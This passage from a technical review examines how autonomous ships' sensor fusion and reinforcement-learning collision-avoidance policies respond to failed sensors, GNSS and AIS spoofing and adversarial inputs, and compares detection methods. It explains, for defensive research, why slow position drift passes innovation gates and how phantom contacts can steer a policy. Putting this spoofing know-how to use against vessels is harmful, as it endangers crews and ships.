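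If each sensor has its own branch of the network, which processes its data before the results are combined, a failed camera cannot disturb the early processing of the lidar data. The software can then leave out the failed branch or give it less weight. In *M3F-UAV* (2026), a study of drones, a small additional network classifies each sensor's input as normal or failed, and the software removes failed inputs before fusion. The researchers simulated a failed camera in training by covering the whole picture, but a camera with salt on one side of its lens is not clearly normal or failed.

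### Results from the water

In *Multimodal and Multiview Deep Fusion for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, Dagdilelis, Grigoriadis and Galeazzi (2025) used a network with separate branches and randomly blacked out sensors during training. They recorded six hours of daytime data on the tugboat *Balder* at Aalborg in Denmark. The network uses ordinary cameras, thermal cameras and lidar to map the 600 by 600 metres around the ship. The table gives the overlap between each predicted area and the true one, divided by the total area the two cover.

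| Inputs | Boats | Buoys | Water | Shoreline | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, thermal cameras and lidar | 15% | 34% | 80% | 26% | 95% |
| Without lidar | 13% | 32% | 78% | 23% | 93% |
| Without lidar and thermal cameras | 11% | 30% | 70% | 22% | 92% |

Without lidar and thermal cameras, the score for boats fell from 15% to 11%, a loss of more than a quarter, while the score for land hardly changed. An average over all five classes would therefore hide much of the effect on the objects a ship must avoid. The comparison has no case without the ordinary cameras, which are probably the most important input. If the researchers trained a new network for each row, as is common in such comparisons, the figures measure what each sensor adds to a design, and a network that loses a sensor during a voyage could do worse.

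*MULTIAQUA* (2025) comes closer to a real failure because it withheld inputs from trained networks. It tested them on night-time scenes with each sensor alone and with every pair. The results varied widely between networks, and several did better without the colour camera. A dark image evidently degraded these networks' results more than a missing one, although the researchers point out that additional data should never make the result worse. Switching off a sensor can therefore be the right response to partial loss.

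Missing data also affect *CmIVTP* (2026), which predicts ships' paths from AIS and surveillance cameras. In a version without information about the surrounding scene, missing data roughly doubled both the average distance between predicted and true positions (from 0.64 to 1.27) and the error at the end of the path (from 0.79 to 1.56). The figures combine gaps in the two sources, so they do not show whether losing AIS or the camera is worse.

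Other studies use "robust" more narrowly, to describe performance in poor light or weather while every sensor is working. *WS-DETR* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a camera with a short-range radar and tests the network on WaterScenes, a collection of 54,120 pictures with matching radar data. Average precision was 91.4 percent overall, 85.7 percent in bad light and 84.9 percent in bad weather, with both sensors working throughout. *Aeolus Ocean* (Vekinis and Perantonis, 2023) likewise describes simulated encounters by day and night and in different weather, none with a failed sensor.

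The comparisons by Yin and colleagues do give an indirect idea of the radar's value. One standard detector, YOLOv8-M, scored 84.4 percent with a camera alone and 88.0 percent with camera and radar. The gap was 3.6 percentage points overall, 5.3 in bad light and 2.9 in bad weather. The evidence is indirect because these are again separate networks, and the camera-only version was trained without radar.

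Bad weather is a poor substitute for a failed sensor because a rainy picture still contains some information about the present scene, whereas a frozen picture may be perfectly sharp but contain none. A failure detector trained to recognise covered lenses would probably miss the frozen picture, and the fusion network would keep placing a ship where it was when the picture froze.

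## How bad inputs change the choices of learned collision avoidance

A misplaced ship in the fused picture causes harm only when software acts on it. In learned collision avoidance, that software is called a policy. It takes a list of numbers describing the situation (the observation) and returns a command for the rudder or the engine. The policy has no other information about the sea, so if a failed sensor produces the same numbers as clear water, the policy returns the same command as it would in clear water.

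### How a policy learns to steer

Developers who use reinforcement learning train a policy, usually a neural network, in a simulator. At each step the policy receives an observation and returns a command, the simulator moves the ships, and a formula turns the result into a number called the reward. The reward might be slightly positive for progress along the route and strongly negative for a collision. The training program adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a whole voyage. *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy that starts with no information about ships or rules and is trained only to increase this total.

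Researchers call software that learns this way an agent. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) describes an agent trained to steer a tanker using AIS data. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to steer a model of a supply ship using range sensors, which could represent radar or lidar.

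| | Tanker agent | Supply-ship agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | 320 m long, engine speed fixed at about 14 knots | 1:70 scale model |
| Observation of own ship | Speed ahead and sideways, rate of turn and its change, rudder angle, distance and bearing of the goal | Speed ahead and sideways, rate of turn, distance from the planned path, two heading errors |
| Observation of others | For each ship: angle between the headings, speed, distance, bearing, type of encounter, collision risk | For each sector around the ship: closeness of obstacles, velocity of the nearest moving one |
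| Command | Every 3 seconds: rudder 5° to port, 5° to starboard or unchanged | Forward force and turning force |
| Reward | Progress towards the goal; penalties for collision risk, wrong turns to port and needless steering | Progress along the path; penalties for collision risk, nearby obstacles and collisions |
| Simulator | Calm sea; up to three other ships on straight courses | Calm sea; round islands and ships on straight courses |

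Both agents did well with correct inputs. The tanker agent had no collisions in 24 encounters with a single ship or in the Imazu problems, a standard set of encounters with up to three ships. The supply-ship agent followed the rules in all 100 runs of each of three encounter types, although 100 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

The tanker agent depends on AIS for every other ship's position, course and speed. Waltz and Okhrin acknowledge that it has no information about boats without AIS or about shallow water. They add that AIS data can be late or noisy, which is partly why they gave the network a short memory, but they did not test either problem. The supply-ship agent gets obstacles' velocities directly from the simulator, but Larsen and colleagues note that a real ship would have to estimate them from sensor data. Both agents also need their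 own correct position, the tanker to find its goal and the supply ship to measure its distance from the path.

Some agents do not rely on AIS. Vekinis and Perantonis used simulated radar, sonar and camera detections instead, which they suggest could help when other ships have switched off their AIS.

### The same policy with an error in its input

The faulty case adds one term to the normal one:

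action = π(o + δ)

Here π is the policy, o is the correct observation, and δ is the error in that observation. Training fixes π before the ship sails, so a sensor fault can affect the command only through δ.

Random noise is a new and independent error at every step, with an average of zero. Software can reduce it by combining several observations. If each position is off by 20 metres, the average of 25 positions is off by about 4 metres (20/√25), provided the software allows for the ship's motion between observations.

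When software replaces a missing value with zero, the error is as large as the true value. The supply-ship agent's closeness value is 0 when a sector is clear for 1,500 metres and 1 at a collision. It is 0.37 for an obstacle 100 metres away and 0.58 for one 20 metres away, so replacing it with zero causes a larger error the nearer the obstacle is.

Researchers usually measure the effect of a deliberately chosen error by the worst case, the most harmful error up to some size ε. Averaging does not protect against such an error, because it can point the same way at every step. An error that was not aimed at the ship can also persist, for example when a receiver has a wrong setting or picks up GNSS spoofing meant for another target.

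### Moving one ship a mile to the east

Suppose an autonomous ship steers north at 12 knots, and another ship 6 nautical miles ahead steers south at 12 knots. They approach each other at 24 knots, so TCPA is 15 minutes and DCPA is zero. The table gives the TCPA and DCPA that software would calculate from satellite positions and AIS if some positions were false but the courses and speeds were correct.

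| Positions shifted | Range | DCPA | TCPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 miles | 0 | 15 min |
| Other ship's, 1 mile east | 6.1 miles | 1 mile | 15 min |
| Both ships', 1 mile east | 6 miles | 0 | 15 min |
| Both ships', to one false point | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the other ship's position is wrong, a planner set to pass at half a mile stays on its collision course because the other ship appears to be passing clear. Later reports seem to confirm this, since the calculated bearing of the other ship widens from 9 degrees at 6 miles to 18 degrees at 3 miles. An officer on the bridge would see the ship stay dead ahead.

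Waltz and Okhrin's formulas can be used to calculate how this error would appear in the tanker agent's observation. The calculation of collision risk in the last row assumes that their formula takes TCPA in seconds and that the tanker's safety zone extends three ship lengths to starboard.

| Input about the other ship | True value | With the false position |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between headings | 180° | 180° |
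| Speed | 12 knots | 12 knots |
| Distance | 6 miles | 6.1 miles |
| Bearing from the bow | 0° | 9.5° to starboard |
| Type of encounter | Head-on | None |
| Collision risk, from 0 to 1 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Four of the six inputs have changed, but comparing them would not reveal the error because the software calculates them all from the same position, which keeps them consistent with one another.

The change in the type of encounter may matter most. The agent's software classes an encounter as head-on only if the other ship is within 5 degrees of the bow. At 9.5 degrees, the encounter no longer qualifies, and the headings are too nearly opposite for a crossing, so the software applies no rule. During training, the agent was penalized for turning to port in a head-on encounter but not in an unclassified one. If it turned to port to widen the apparent gap, it would head west. The officers of the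 other ship, which is southbound, would go by radar or by eye and turn to starboard as the rules require, which would also take them west. The formulas give the agent's inputs but not its choice, so it might instead hold its course or turn to starboard.

If only the autonomous ship's own position is false, the calculated DCPA is again 1 mile. The ship also broadcasts that position, so software on the other ship that relied on AIS would calculate the same apparently safe distance. Both ships could then stay on a collision course with no discrepancy between their calculations.

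When both ships' positions shift equally, the danger is that the software misplaces charted hazards relative to the autonomous ship. Suppose a shoal lies half a mile east of the ship. If the ship's position is shifted a mile east, the software places the shoal half a mile to the west, and a wide starboard turn to avoid the other ship can take the autonomous ship onto the shoal.

If both receivers compute the same false point, the range is zero and the tanker agent's collision risk is 1, the value for a collision. The agent encountered this value in training, because Waltz and Okhrin let voyages continue after a collision to give it more experience of dangerous situations. In those voyages the distance grew again as the ships moved apart, but here it stays at zero whatever the rudder does, so the agent gets no indication of which turn would help. If the false point is also stationary and both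 ships report zero speed, TCPA is undefined and the software may pass on an error value.

### Empty lists, strange values and old errors

The tanker agent's network needs data on at least one other ship. When there is none, the software inserts an artificial ship with no collision risk. One in ten training voyages had no other ships, so the agent often practiced sailing straight to its goal with this input. A failed AIS receiver would produce the same input if the software assumed that an empty list meant no ships were nearby.

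The supply-ship agent has a similar problem in each sector. Its closeness value describes how far the ship could travel through gaps wide enough for its hull, so the value can be zero even when a small obstacle is present. Larsen and colleagues added the velocity of the nearest moving obstacle partly to reveal such cases, but this velocity is also zero when nothing in the sector is moving. If the tracker loses a small boat and the software enters zeros, the observation may not show the boat at all.

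Very large errors can give a policy inputs outside the range it was trained on. Waltz and Okhrin divide speeds by 7 metres a second before passing them to the network, and the ships in training gave values of no more than about 1.2. A false speed of 100 knots, like the one AIS briefly reported off Long Beach, would give 7.3. The network would still return a command, but it was not trained on speeds that high, so the command may not be sensible. A simple upper limit on speed would catch this error, but it would not catch a false speed of 15 knots.

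Learned policies can sometimes cope with situations they did not meet in training. The tanker agent trained with at most three other ships, yet when eight ships all used its policy, they crossed one another's paths without a collision. This result is encouraging for unfamiliar traffic, but the positions in the test were correct and consistent, so it did not test how the agent responds to false ones.

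A policy or predictor with memory receives earlier observations along with the current one, so an error can keep affecting it after the cause has ended. The tanker agent keeps two earlier observations, 3 seconds apart, so a single false report affects its input for another 6 seconds. *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance* (Hart, Waltz and Okhrin, 2023) uses a network that predicts a ship's path from its last 75 positions, taken every 5 seconds. A false position stays in that history for just over six minutes.

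A longer position history also reduces the effect of each error. If one position is wrong by a nautical mile, a plain average of 3 positions shifts by 617 metres, while an average of 75 shifts by 25 metres. A neural network doesn't weight all positions equally, so its error could be larger or smaller than either figure. But if the false positions continue, they eventually fill the whole history.

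### Predictors that learn from false tracks

DCPA and TCPA calculated by assuming a straight course are misleading when the other ship is about to turn. Hart and colleagues therefore trained their predictor on 137 real AIS tracks from waters near Ebeltoft in Denmark, where ships follow a curve between the harbour and the open sea. Over nearly 17 minutes, the predictor's median error was about 60 metres.

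The researchers removed duplicate and incomplete AIS records before training, but this would not remove a false track that is complete and has no duplicates. In a set of this size, ten false tracks along the same line would make up about 7 percent of the training data, and the network could learn to predict that real ships will follow that line. Hart and colleagues did not test this. Their method relies on ships behaving much as they did in the training data. Judging by the Georgia Tech search, false tracks should be rare in most collections but more common in data from the Black Sea.

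False positions during a voyage can still cause errors in a predictor trained on correct data. The predictor needs the ship's absolute position as well as its recent movements, because the movements before the curve do not indicate that a turn is coming. For a ship travelling at 16 knots, a position shift of 500 metres along the route would make the predicted turn about a minute early or late. This could happen even if both ships' positions shifted equally, which would leave the straight-line DCPA correct.

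An agent that misjudges whether an approaching ship will turn can choose the wrong manoeuvre. In Hart and colleagues' test encounters, the agent should hold its course if the other ship is about to follow the curve, and turn to starboard if that ship will continue straight ahead.

### A phantom ahead and a real ship abeam

A phantom ship can be dangerous because the policy may turn towards a real ship to avoid it. Suppose an autonomous ship and a real ship a mile to its starboard both steer north at 12 knots, so the distance between them stays constant. AIS then shows a phantom dead ahead, heading south. Avoiding it calls for a turn to starboard, towards the real ship.

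If the autonomous ship turns 30 degrees and the real ship holds its course, the two come within 0.26 miles (about 480 metres) of each other after roughly nine minutes. A policy with correct data on the real ship would probably try to avoid this, but the phantom leaves it fewer choices. A turn to port breaks the rule for head-on encounters, and the tanker agent cannot slow down because Waltz and Okhrin let it control only the rudder. The phantom might only delay a ship that could slow down.

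### Experiments with faulty inputs

Hart and colleagues ran the most direct test of a ship policy with false positions. Their agent travels at 8 metres a second (about 16 knots) and has four minutes to avoid colliding with an oncoming ship that follows a real AIS track. Three other ships move in straight lines. At every step, the researchers added random errors to the north and east coordinates of all the ships, including the agent's own. The errors had a standard deviation of 0, 5, 10 or 20 metres. They ran 100 encounters for each agent, noise level and scenario. Their reward formula treats any distance of 300 metres or less as a collision.

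As the noise increased, the agents without the predictor collided much more often, especially when the oncoming ship did not turn. Collision rates changed little for the agents that also received DCPA and TCPA from the predictor. The rates appear only in a graph. With 100 runs, a rate near 50 percent is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

Position errors of up to 20 metres may matter so much, even though the collision distance is 300 metres, because they distort velocity estimates. If software calculates a ship's velocity from two positions 5 seconds apart, and each is off by 20 metres, the typical velocity error is 5.7 metres a second in each direction, more than two-thirds of the agent's own speed. The predictor uses a much longer history, so single errors affect it less.

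The comparison also favours the predictor because Hart and colleagues added noise to its training data, to make it generalise better, but trained the policies on correct positions. The result could therefore come from the memory, the noise in training, or both. Part of the advantage is unrelated to faults, since the agents with the predictor also had fewer collisions when every position was correct.

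*Enhanced method* reports a similar robustness for a general obstacle-avoidance agent. 

*Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2022) multiplied every input by random noise at each step and measured how often the agent still succeeded. Zero multiplied by noise is still zero, so this noise cannot make a ship appear in an empty sector, and it hardly changes values close to zero.

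Other studies test robustness to changes in the ship rather than to sensor faults. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Autonomous Shipping*, Lesy, Anwar and Mercelis (2024) changed a simulated vessel's mass and turn rate after training. One agent still performed decently at ten times the normal turn rate, while another quickly got worse as the mass increased. These results are useful for a barge that takes on cargo, but the researchers injected no sensor faults.

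*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) added one, three or five false AIS or radar contacts to maritime scenes, with 100 examples of each number. The perception system assigned lower confidence to contacts that did not match across sensors. This result depends on the assumption that a matching false radar contact is very hard to produce. The experiment measured confidence but did not include a manoeuvre, so it does not show how false contacts would change a ship's collision avoidance.

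None of these ship experiments gave a policy a lasting false position or a phantom ship and then counted collisions. The best of them used 20-metre noise, which averages out over time and is about one-ninetieth of the mile in the worked example.

### A drone with a working camera and a false position

The nearest evidence on the effects of a lasting false position comes from a drone study, *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025), which tested a learned controller in a flight simulator. The controller received a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever is in view. It also received the distance and direction to its destination, which the software calculated using the drone's GPS position.

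An obstacle stood 100 metres from the start. The destination was 150 metres ahead, directly behind the obstacle in one layout and 30 metres to the side in the other. The drone reached its destination in both layouts when its GPS position was correct, but hit the obstacle in both when the researchers slowly shifted that position, although the depth image was correct throughout.

Jung and colleagues attribute this to the network's structure, which combines the image and the position data to produce a single command. The direction of the destination can therefore outweigh a visible obstacle. The supply-ship agent also feeds its distance from the path and the closeness of obstacles into one network, so the same conflict could arise. A working radar would not necessarily protect such an agent from a false GNSS position.

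The study is weak evidence about how often this would happen. It covers two layouts and gives no collision rate. The researchers modelled the spoofing and the learned controller separately, and assumed an attacker who could observe the drone's true position. A drone can turn within a few metres and may pass close to buildings, while a ship turns slowly and normally leaves much wider margins.

### Classical planners with the same bad data

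A classical planner would also fail in the worked example, because it would calculate a DCPA of 1 mile from the false position and keep its course. But its formula lets an engineer work out the largest possible error in DCPA. If the velocities are correct, an error in the relative position changes DCPA by no more than the size of that error. To keep half a mile of clearance with position errors of up to 0.1 miles, the planner can therefore require a calculated DCPA of 0.6 miles. A neural network has no such simple limit, and a small change in its input might switch it from one manoeuvre to another.

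*Distributional Reinforcement Learning based Integrated Decision Making and Control* (Lin, Szenher and colleagues, 2024) compares learned and classical planners on the same imperfect data. In its simulations, small vessels in wind and waves detected one another by lidar. The six learned planners had trained with random errors in the position, speed and size of nearby objects. One classical planner, artificial potential fields, treats the goal as attracting the vessel and obstacles as repelling it. The other, model predictive control, simulates several possible commands and selects the one with the best predicted result.

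Each planner made 600 runs, in settings ranging from three vessels in open water to five vessels among four buoys. A run failed if there was a collision or if any vessel took more than 90 seconds. Rainbow, one of the learned planners, failed completely in the two hardest settings, and Lin and colleagues suggest that noise in its observations may have been partly responsible. Their report that the classical planners were less safe than the learned ones, especially in the complex settings, is therefore too general.

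Average travel times, in seconds, show how much slower some of the planners were than others. AC-IQN is the researchers' own method, and SAC was the learned planner closest to it in safety.

| Planner | 3 vessels, no buoys | 5 vessels, no buoys | 5 vessels, 4 buoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-IQN (learned) | 17.2 | 20.2 | 22.8 |
| SAC (learned) | 24.1 | 30.0 | 32.4 |
| Artificial potential fields | 22.4 | 25.8 | 24.5 |
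| Model predictive control | 18.0 | 20.7 | 33.6 |

These results contradict the idea that a classical planner is automatically safer when perception is poor. They do not show how much bad data worsened each planner's performance, because there were no runs with perfect perception. The errors were also small. The lidar noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, presumably in metres, and the vessels' measurements of their own motion had no added noise.

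Some of the difference may exist even with perfect data. In Waltz and Okhrin's tests with correct inputs, artificial potential fields led to collisions in two of the Imazu problems. The other classical method they tested, which rules out velocities that would lead to a collision, avoided all collisions but sometimes crossed ahead of another ship.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to train the policy on faulty observations, o + δ. Lin and colleagues did this with random noise, but they did not train an otherwise identical agent without it, so their results don't show how much the noise helped or harmed performance. Training with random noise can teach a policy to tolerate small errors, but it gives the policy no practice with large, consistent ones, such as a ship whose reported position is always a mile off.

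Policies need different training to handle missing data. Developers could remove ships from the observation at random, as others have done with camera and lidar data, and add an input that distinguishes "no data" from "no ship". Without that input, the policy would have to treat every apparently empty sea as if it might contain ships, which might make it slow down or steer needlessly when all the sensors were working. None of the ship policies described here was trained this way.

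Worst-case training adds a second program that learns to disturb the agent as harmfully as possible. Lesy and colleagues list it as future work and report no results. For false AIS and radar contacts, *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* considers training on manipulated inputs ineffective. One likely reason is that an agent that learned to ignore plausible false contacts would also ignore real ships.

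A policy can also allow for the worst case when it chooses a command, without new training. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this for a simulated robot among pedestrians. In simplified form, the rule is

action = the a with the largest value of min Q(o + δ, a), for all δ up to size ε

Q is the network's estimate of the total future reward if the robot chooses action a. The method finds the lowest Q each action could have if the observation were wrong by up to ε, then selects the action for which that value is highest. A larger ε led to fewer collisions, both with random noise and with deliberately chosen errors.

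On a ship, the drawback of this method would depend on the size of the error it has to allow for. An allowance of 20 metres would barely affect a planner set to keep half a mile of clearance. With an allowance of 1 mile, the planner would have to treat every ship with a calculated DCPA below 1.5 miles as dangerous. For a ship in the middle of a traffic lane 2 miles wide, that would include every other ship keeping to the lane. The method is therefore better suited to noise than to the position errors that GNSS spoofing can cause.

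Using memory has produced the best measured result on ships, if the advantage in Hart and colleagues' noise test came from the predictor's long history. To handle real tracks, they had to enlarge the predictor's main layer from 64 to 256 units and train it on traffic from the area where the agent would sail. A ship on a long voyage would need such data for each area with similar bends. Any false position would also stay in the predictor's history for several minutes.

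The last option is a safety filter, a separate program that checks each command before it reaches the rudder. It might reject any command that would bring another ship within half a mile. None of these ship studies measured how much such a filter helps, but the worked example suggests when it would. If the filter uses the same AIS position as the policy, it also calculates a DCPA of 1 mile and approves the collision course. If it uses radar, it finds a DCPA of zero and rejects the command. The filter then needs a safe replacement command, and a radar echo from a wave could make it order a turn when no ship is there.

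## How a ship can tell that an input is wrong

A safety filter that gives radar priority over AIS helps only if the software detects that the two disagree. The software can detect a false input from the ship's own past positions if the input changes suddenly enough, but it needs a different kind of sensor if the input changes too slowly.

### Predict, compare, reject

Navigation software predicts each new GNSS position from the last one and from the ship's speed and heading. Engineers call the difference between the measured and the predicted position the innovation. The software squares this difference and divides it by the square of the spread it expects. If the expected spread σ is the same to the north and to the east, the test value is

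q = (Δnorth² + Δeast²)/σ²

When nothing is wrong and the errors follow a normal distribution, q exceeds a limit L with probability e^(−L/2). A limit of 9.21 therefore lets 99 percent of good positions through. With a spread of 10 metres, the software accepts any position inside the gate, a circle around the prediction with a radius of 10 × √9.21, or about 30 metres.

A false jump of 500 metres gives a q of 2,500, and the software rejects the position at once. If the position instead drifts sideways by half a metre a second and the software tests it every second, each position is only half a metre from the prediction, so q is 0.0025. The software accepts the position and bases its next prediction on it. A filter that also estimates the current will attribute the drift to a current of about one knot. After ten minutes the position is 300 metres wrong and the software is still accepting it.

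The software could test less often and carry the position forward by log and compass between tests. After a minute, the same drift reaches 30 metres, the edge of the gate. But real currents also move the ship during that minute, so the expected spread, and therefore the gate, has to grow with the interval.

False alarms limit how tight the gate can be. At one test a second, a 1 percent false-alarm rate means 36 false alarms an hour, too many for a crew to tolerate. In integrity monitoring, engineers set a tolerable false-alarm rate and then calculate how likely a dangerous error is to go undetected.

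### The *White Rose of Drachs*, 2013

Bhatti and Humphreys made this calculation for ships in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (2017) and tested the result in the Mediterranean on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht. In June 2013, by invitation, they sent counterfeit signals to the yacht's GPS receivers. The displayed position drifted slowly off the planned line, and the captain steered to bring it back. The display showed the yacht within 200 metres of the line while it was actually moving away.

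Bhatti and Humphreys's detector predicts the ship's position from the gyrocompass and the Doppler log, which uses sound to measure speed through the water. The Doppler log was not working during the experiment, so they assumed a constant speed of 15 knots because the engine stayed at "full ahead". They ran the detector afterwards on the recorded data, so nobody on the bridge received an alarm.

If the interval between tests is short, a slow drift looks like the effect of a current, but if it is long, the ship can reach danger before the next test. Bhatti and Humphreys chose the interval that gave the best protection against the worst drift they considered plausible. In simulations with drifts of 0.1 to 1 metre a second and one false alarm a month, the protection depended on how much room the ship had.

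| Room on either side of the planned line | Chance that the worst drift carries the ship beyond it unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 400 m or less | More than 90% |
| 3 km | 67%, with a test about every 100 minutes |
| 7 km or more | Close to zero |

For the yacht, they set the limit at 200 metres, as in a narrow harbour approach, and the best interval was 250 seconds. Allowing one false alarm a month then means allowing one in about 10,400 tests, which raises the limit on q from 9.21 to 18.5. If the other settings were the same as in the simulations, the expected spread after 250 seconds is about 38 metres, nearly all of it from the current, and the gate has a radius of about 160 metres.

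| Stage | False drift | Drift between two tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 0.5 m/s, until the yacht was 200 m off its line | 125 m | Not detected |
| Aggressive | 2 m/s, from 200 to 700 m | 500 m | Detected before 700 m in four of five analyses |

The five analyses used the same recording but started the series of tests at different points in it. The aggressive stage reached 700 metres in a little over four minutes, so a detection came within that time. By then the yacht had been drifting for about seven minutes. The calculation gave the worst drift a 90 percent chance of passing the 200-metre limit unnoticed, so the miss in the subtle stage was unsurprising.

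This was one trip on one yacht without a working log. A working log would have removed the uncertainty about speed through the water but not about the current, and the current hid the drift. Log and compass can protect a ship with several kilometres of clear water on each side, but they are too weak a check in a strait or a harbour approach.

### Matching the radar picture with the chart

The bridge crew can check the ship's reported position by seeing whether radar echoes from coasts and buoys line up with their charted positions. This check does not depend on the current. Bhatti and Humphreys expected a significant improvement if ships used it fully. They explained that many crews don't because tides, coarse charts and errors in the radar's range and bearing often put the echoes out of line with the chart, even on a normal day.

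Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection*, automated the comparison and tested it on radar data from the South Funen Archipelago in Denmark. Their software takes the nearest echo in each direction as the shoreline. It then tries out many positions and headings for the ship and scores how well the echoes fit the charted coast. In simplified form, the score of one echo is

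score = a·e^(−d²/2s²) + b

where d is the distance from the echo to the nearest charted shore, s is the expected spread, and a and b are constants. The software multiplies the scores of all the echoes and keeps the position and heading with the highest product. The constant b prevents a single stray echo, from a ship or a wave, from ruining an otherwise good match.

Where buoys have radar reflectors, the software then matches stationary echoes with charted buoys and calculates a better position from their distances and bearings. The shoreline match comes first because without it the software might pair an echo with the wrong buoy. The standard deviation of the error was 61 metres for the shoreline match and 21 metres with buoys. The researchers measured both errors against GNSS positions, which they treated as correct.

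The alarm uses only the shoreline position, because buoys are often missing. It monitors the distance between the GNSS position and the radar position. This distance varies along the coast even when GNSS is correct, since some charts are old and some shorelines shift. The software therefore compares the distances in two moving windows, 9 and 18 minutes long and separated by 10 minutes, and raises an alarm if their distributions differ too much.

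To simulate spoofing, Dagdilelis and colleagues added a sideways drift of 20 metres a minute to recorded GNSS positions. In the run they present, a detector that assumed normally distributed values took 9 minutes to raise the alarm, by which time the position was wrong by 180 metres. A more flexible detector, which estimated the distribution from the data, took 5.8 minutes, by which time the error was 116 metres. The subtle drift on the yacht was faster, at 30 metres a minute, and the check against log and compass allowed the error to exceed 200 metres.

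The radar method is probably better near land, but the two results are not strictly comparable. The Danish team chose the detector settings that minimised detection time over 1,000 simulated drifts on the same recorded voyage, so the detectors might do worse on another coast. The team also designed the alarm to go off falsely once a year. With a test every five seconds, a year contains more than six million tests, and confirming the rate would take about a year of undisturbed data.

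The same alarm can also detect a frozen GNSS position. If the position freezes while the ship is travelling at 12 knots, the gap between the GNSS and radar positions grows by 370 metres a minute, more than 18 times as fast as in the simulated drift.

### What each comparison misses

Other pairs of sensors allow similar checks, and each has a kind of falsehood that it cannot expose.

| Comparison | What it can expose | What it misses |
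|---|---|---|
| Radar against AIS | A phantom ship without an echo; a ship that does not transmit | A false name on a real ship; a shift that affects every ship's GNSS equally |
| Camera against AIS | A phantom in clear view; a ship of the wrong type | A false distance along the line of sight |
| Radar image against chart | A false own position near land | A shift along a straight coast; anything out of radar range of land |
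| Depth against chart | A false own position over an uneven seabed | A shift to another place with the same depth |

A camera measures distance poorly, so its image may seem to confirm an AIS report that places a ship 4 miles away when the ship is really 2 miles away on the same bearing.

Checking a ship's position against charted depth works best where the seabed slopes. If the seabed falls by 1 metre in 100, a position error of a kilometre changes the charted depth by 10 metres, which any echo sounder would show. On a slope of 1 metre in 1,000, the change is only 1 metre, which could as easily be the tide. Bhatti and Humphreys cite work on underwater vehicles suggesting that maps with a 20-metre grid may be enough to fix a position to about 10 metres where the terrain varies enough. Finer maps covered only a tiny fraction of the seafloor.

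Software can learn more from the pattern of disagreement across all the ships and coasts in view than from any one pair.

| Radar echoes against AIS | Radar echoes against chart | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| One ship out of place | In line | That ship's AIS report is wrong |
| All ships out of place by the same distance and direction | Coast out of place too | Own GNSS position is wrong |
| All ships in line | Coast out of place | A false signal has shifted every ship in the area equally |
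| Ships out of place, more so the farther away they are | Coast turned about the ship | Own heading is wrong |

In the third row, every AIS symbol lines up with its radar echo even though the ship's own position is wrong, so a match with ten other ships does not confirm that position. On the open ocean there is no coast to compare with the chart, and the ship can check its position only against an estimate from its speed log and compass.

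Radar can also provide a clue that the GNSS position is wrong. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that when a radar display uses GNSS to keep land echoes fixed on the screen, a drifting position makes them creep across it. An officer could see this movement, and a program could detect it by tracking a headland or a lighthouse and checking whether it appears to move.

### A confidence score from three sensors

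Cross-checks can raise or lower the confidence in each detected object instead of giving a yes or no. Mathew Walter, Aaron Barrett and Kimberly Tam of the University of Plymouth used them this way in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025). They collected their data with the *Bauza*, an uncrewed research boat, in Plymouth waters between 2022 and 2024.

Three neural networks look for contacts in the AIS display, the radar display and the camera picture. Each gives a contact a confidence between 0 and 1. The system then makes three checks:

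- whether the other sensors that should detect the contact do so
- whether the positions agree
- whether details such as the ship's size agree

A contact gains a fixed amount for each check it passes and loses the same amount for each check it fails. The final confidence is

C = C₀ + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃, cut off at 0 and 1

where C₀ is the network's original confidence, δ is the amount for each check, and s is +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The developer chooses the amounts. With 0.3 for each, a phantom that starts at 0.74 and fails all three checks would end at −0.16, which the cut-off turns into zero. The system does not delete such a contact but shows the low score to a remote operator.

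The system had to cope with small, computed changes to the pixels of the displays and with patches in the camera picture, both meant to make the networks detect objects that were not there. The main measure was the mean squared error of the system's confidence that a contact was real. The correct value is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one, so a confidence of 0.7 in a false contact gives a squared error of 0.49.

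| Test | Networks alone | With cross-checks | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | None tested |
| Altered pixels | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (image compression) |
| Misleading patch in the camera picture | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (training on such patches) |

Simple image compression protected against altered pixels better than the cross-checks did, although its results varied more. Walter and colleagues object that compression can also erase distant boats and buoys. No other method protected against the patches better than the cross-checks, because nothing on radar or AIS matched the objects that the camera network reported.

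The last test added false AIS and radar contacts.

| False contacts | Squared error, networks alone | Squared error with cross-checks | Reduction | Average absolute error with cross-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 20% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 29% | 0.64 |

Walter and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the system does better with more false contacts because it has more information to check. The error rose from zero with one false contact to 0.51 with three, then fell only slightly with five. With five, the system still had an average confidence of about 0.64 in contacts that did not exist. The "100%" reduction the paper reports for spoofing applies only to a single false contact.

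The paper does not explain the sharp rise. One possibility is that a single false contact has no other false contact to match it, but when there are several, a false AIS contact and a false radar contact may lie close enough together to seem to confirm each other. Extra contacts would then add false evidence as well as allowing more checks.

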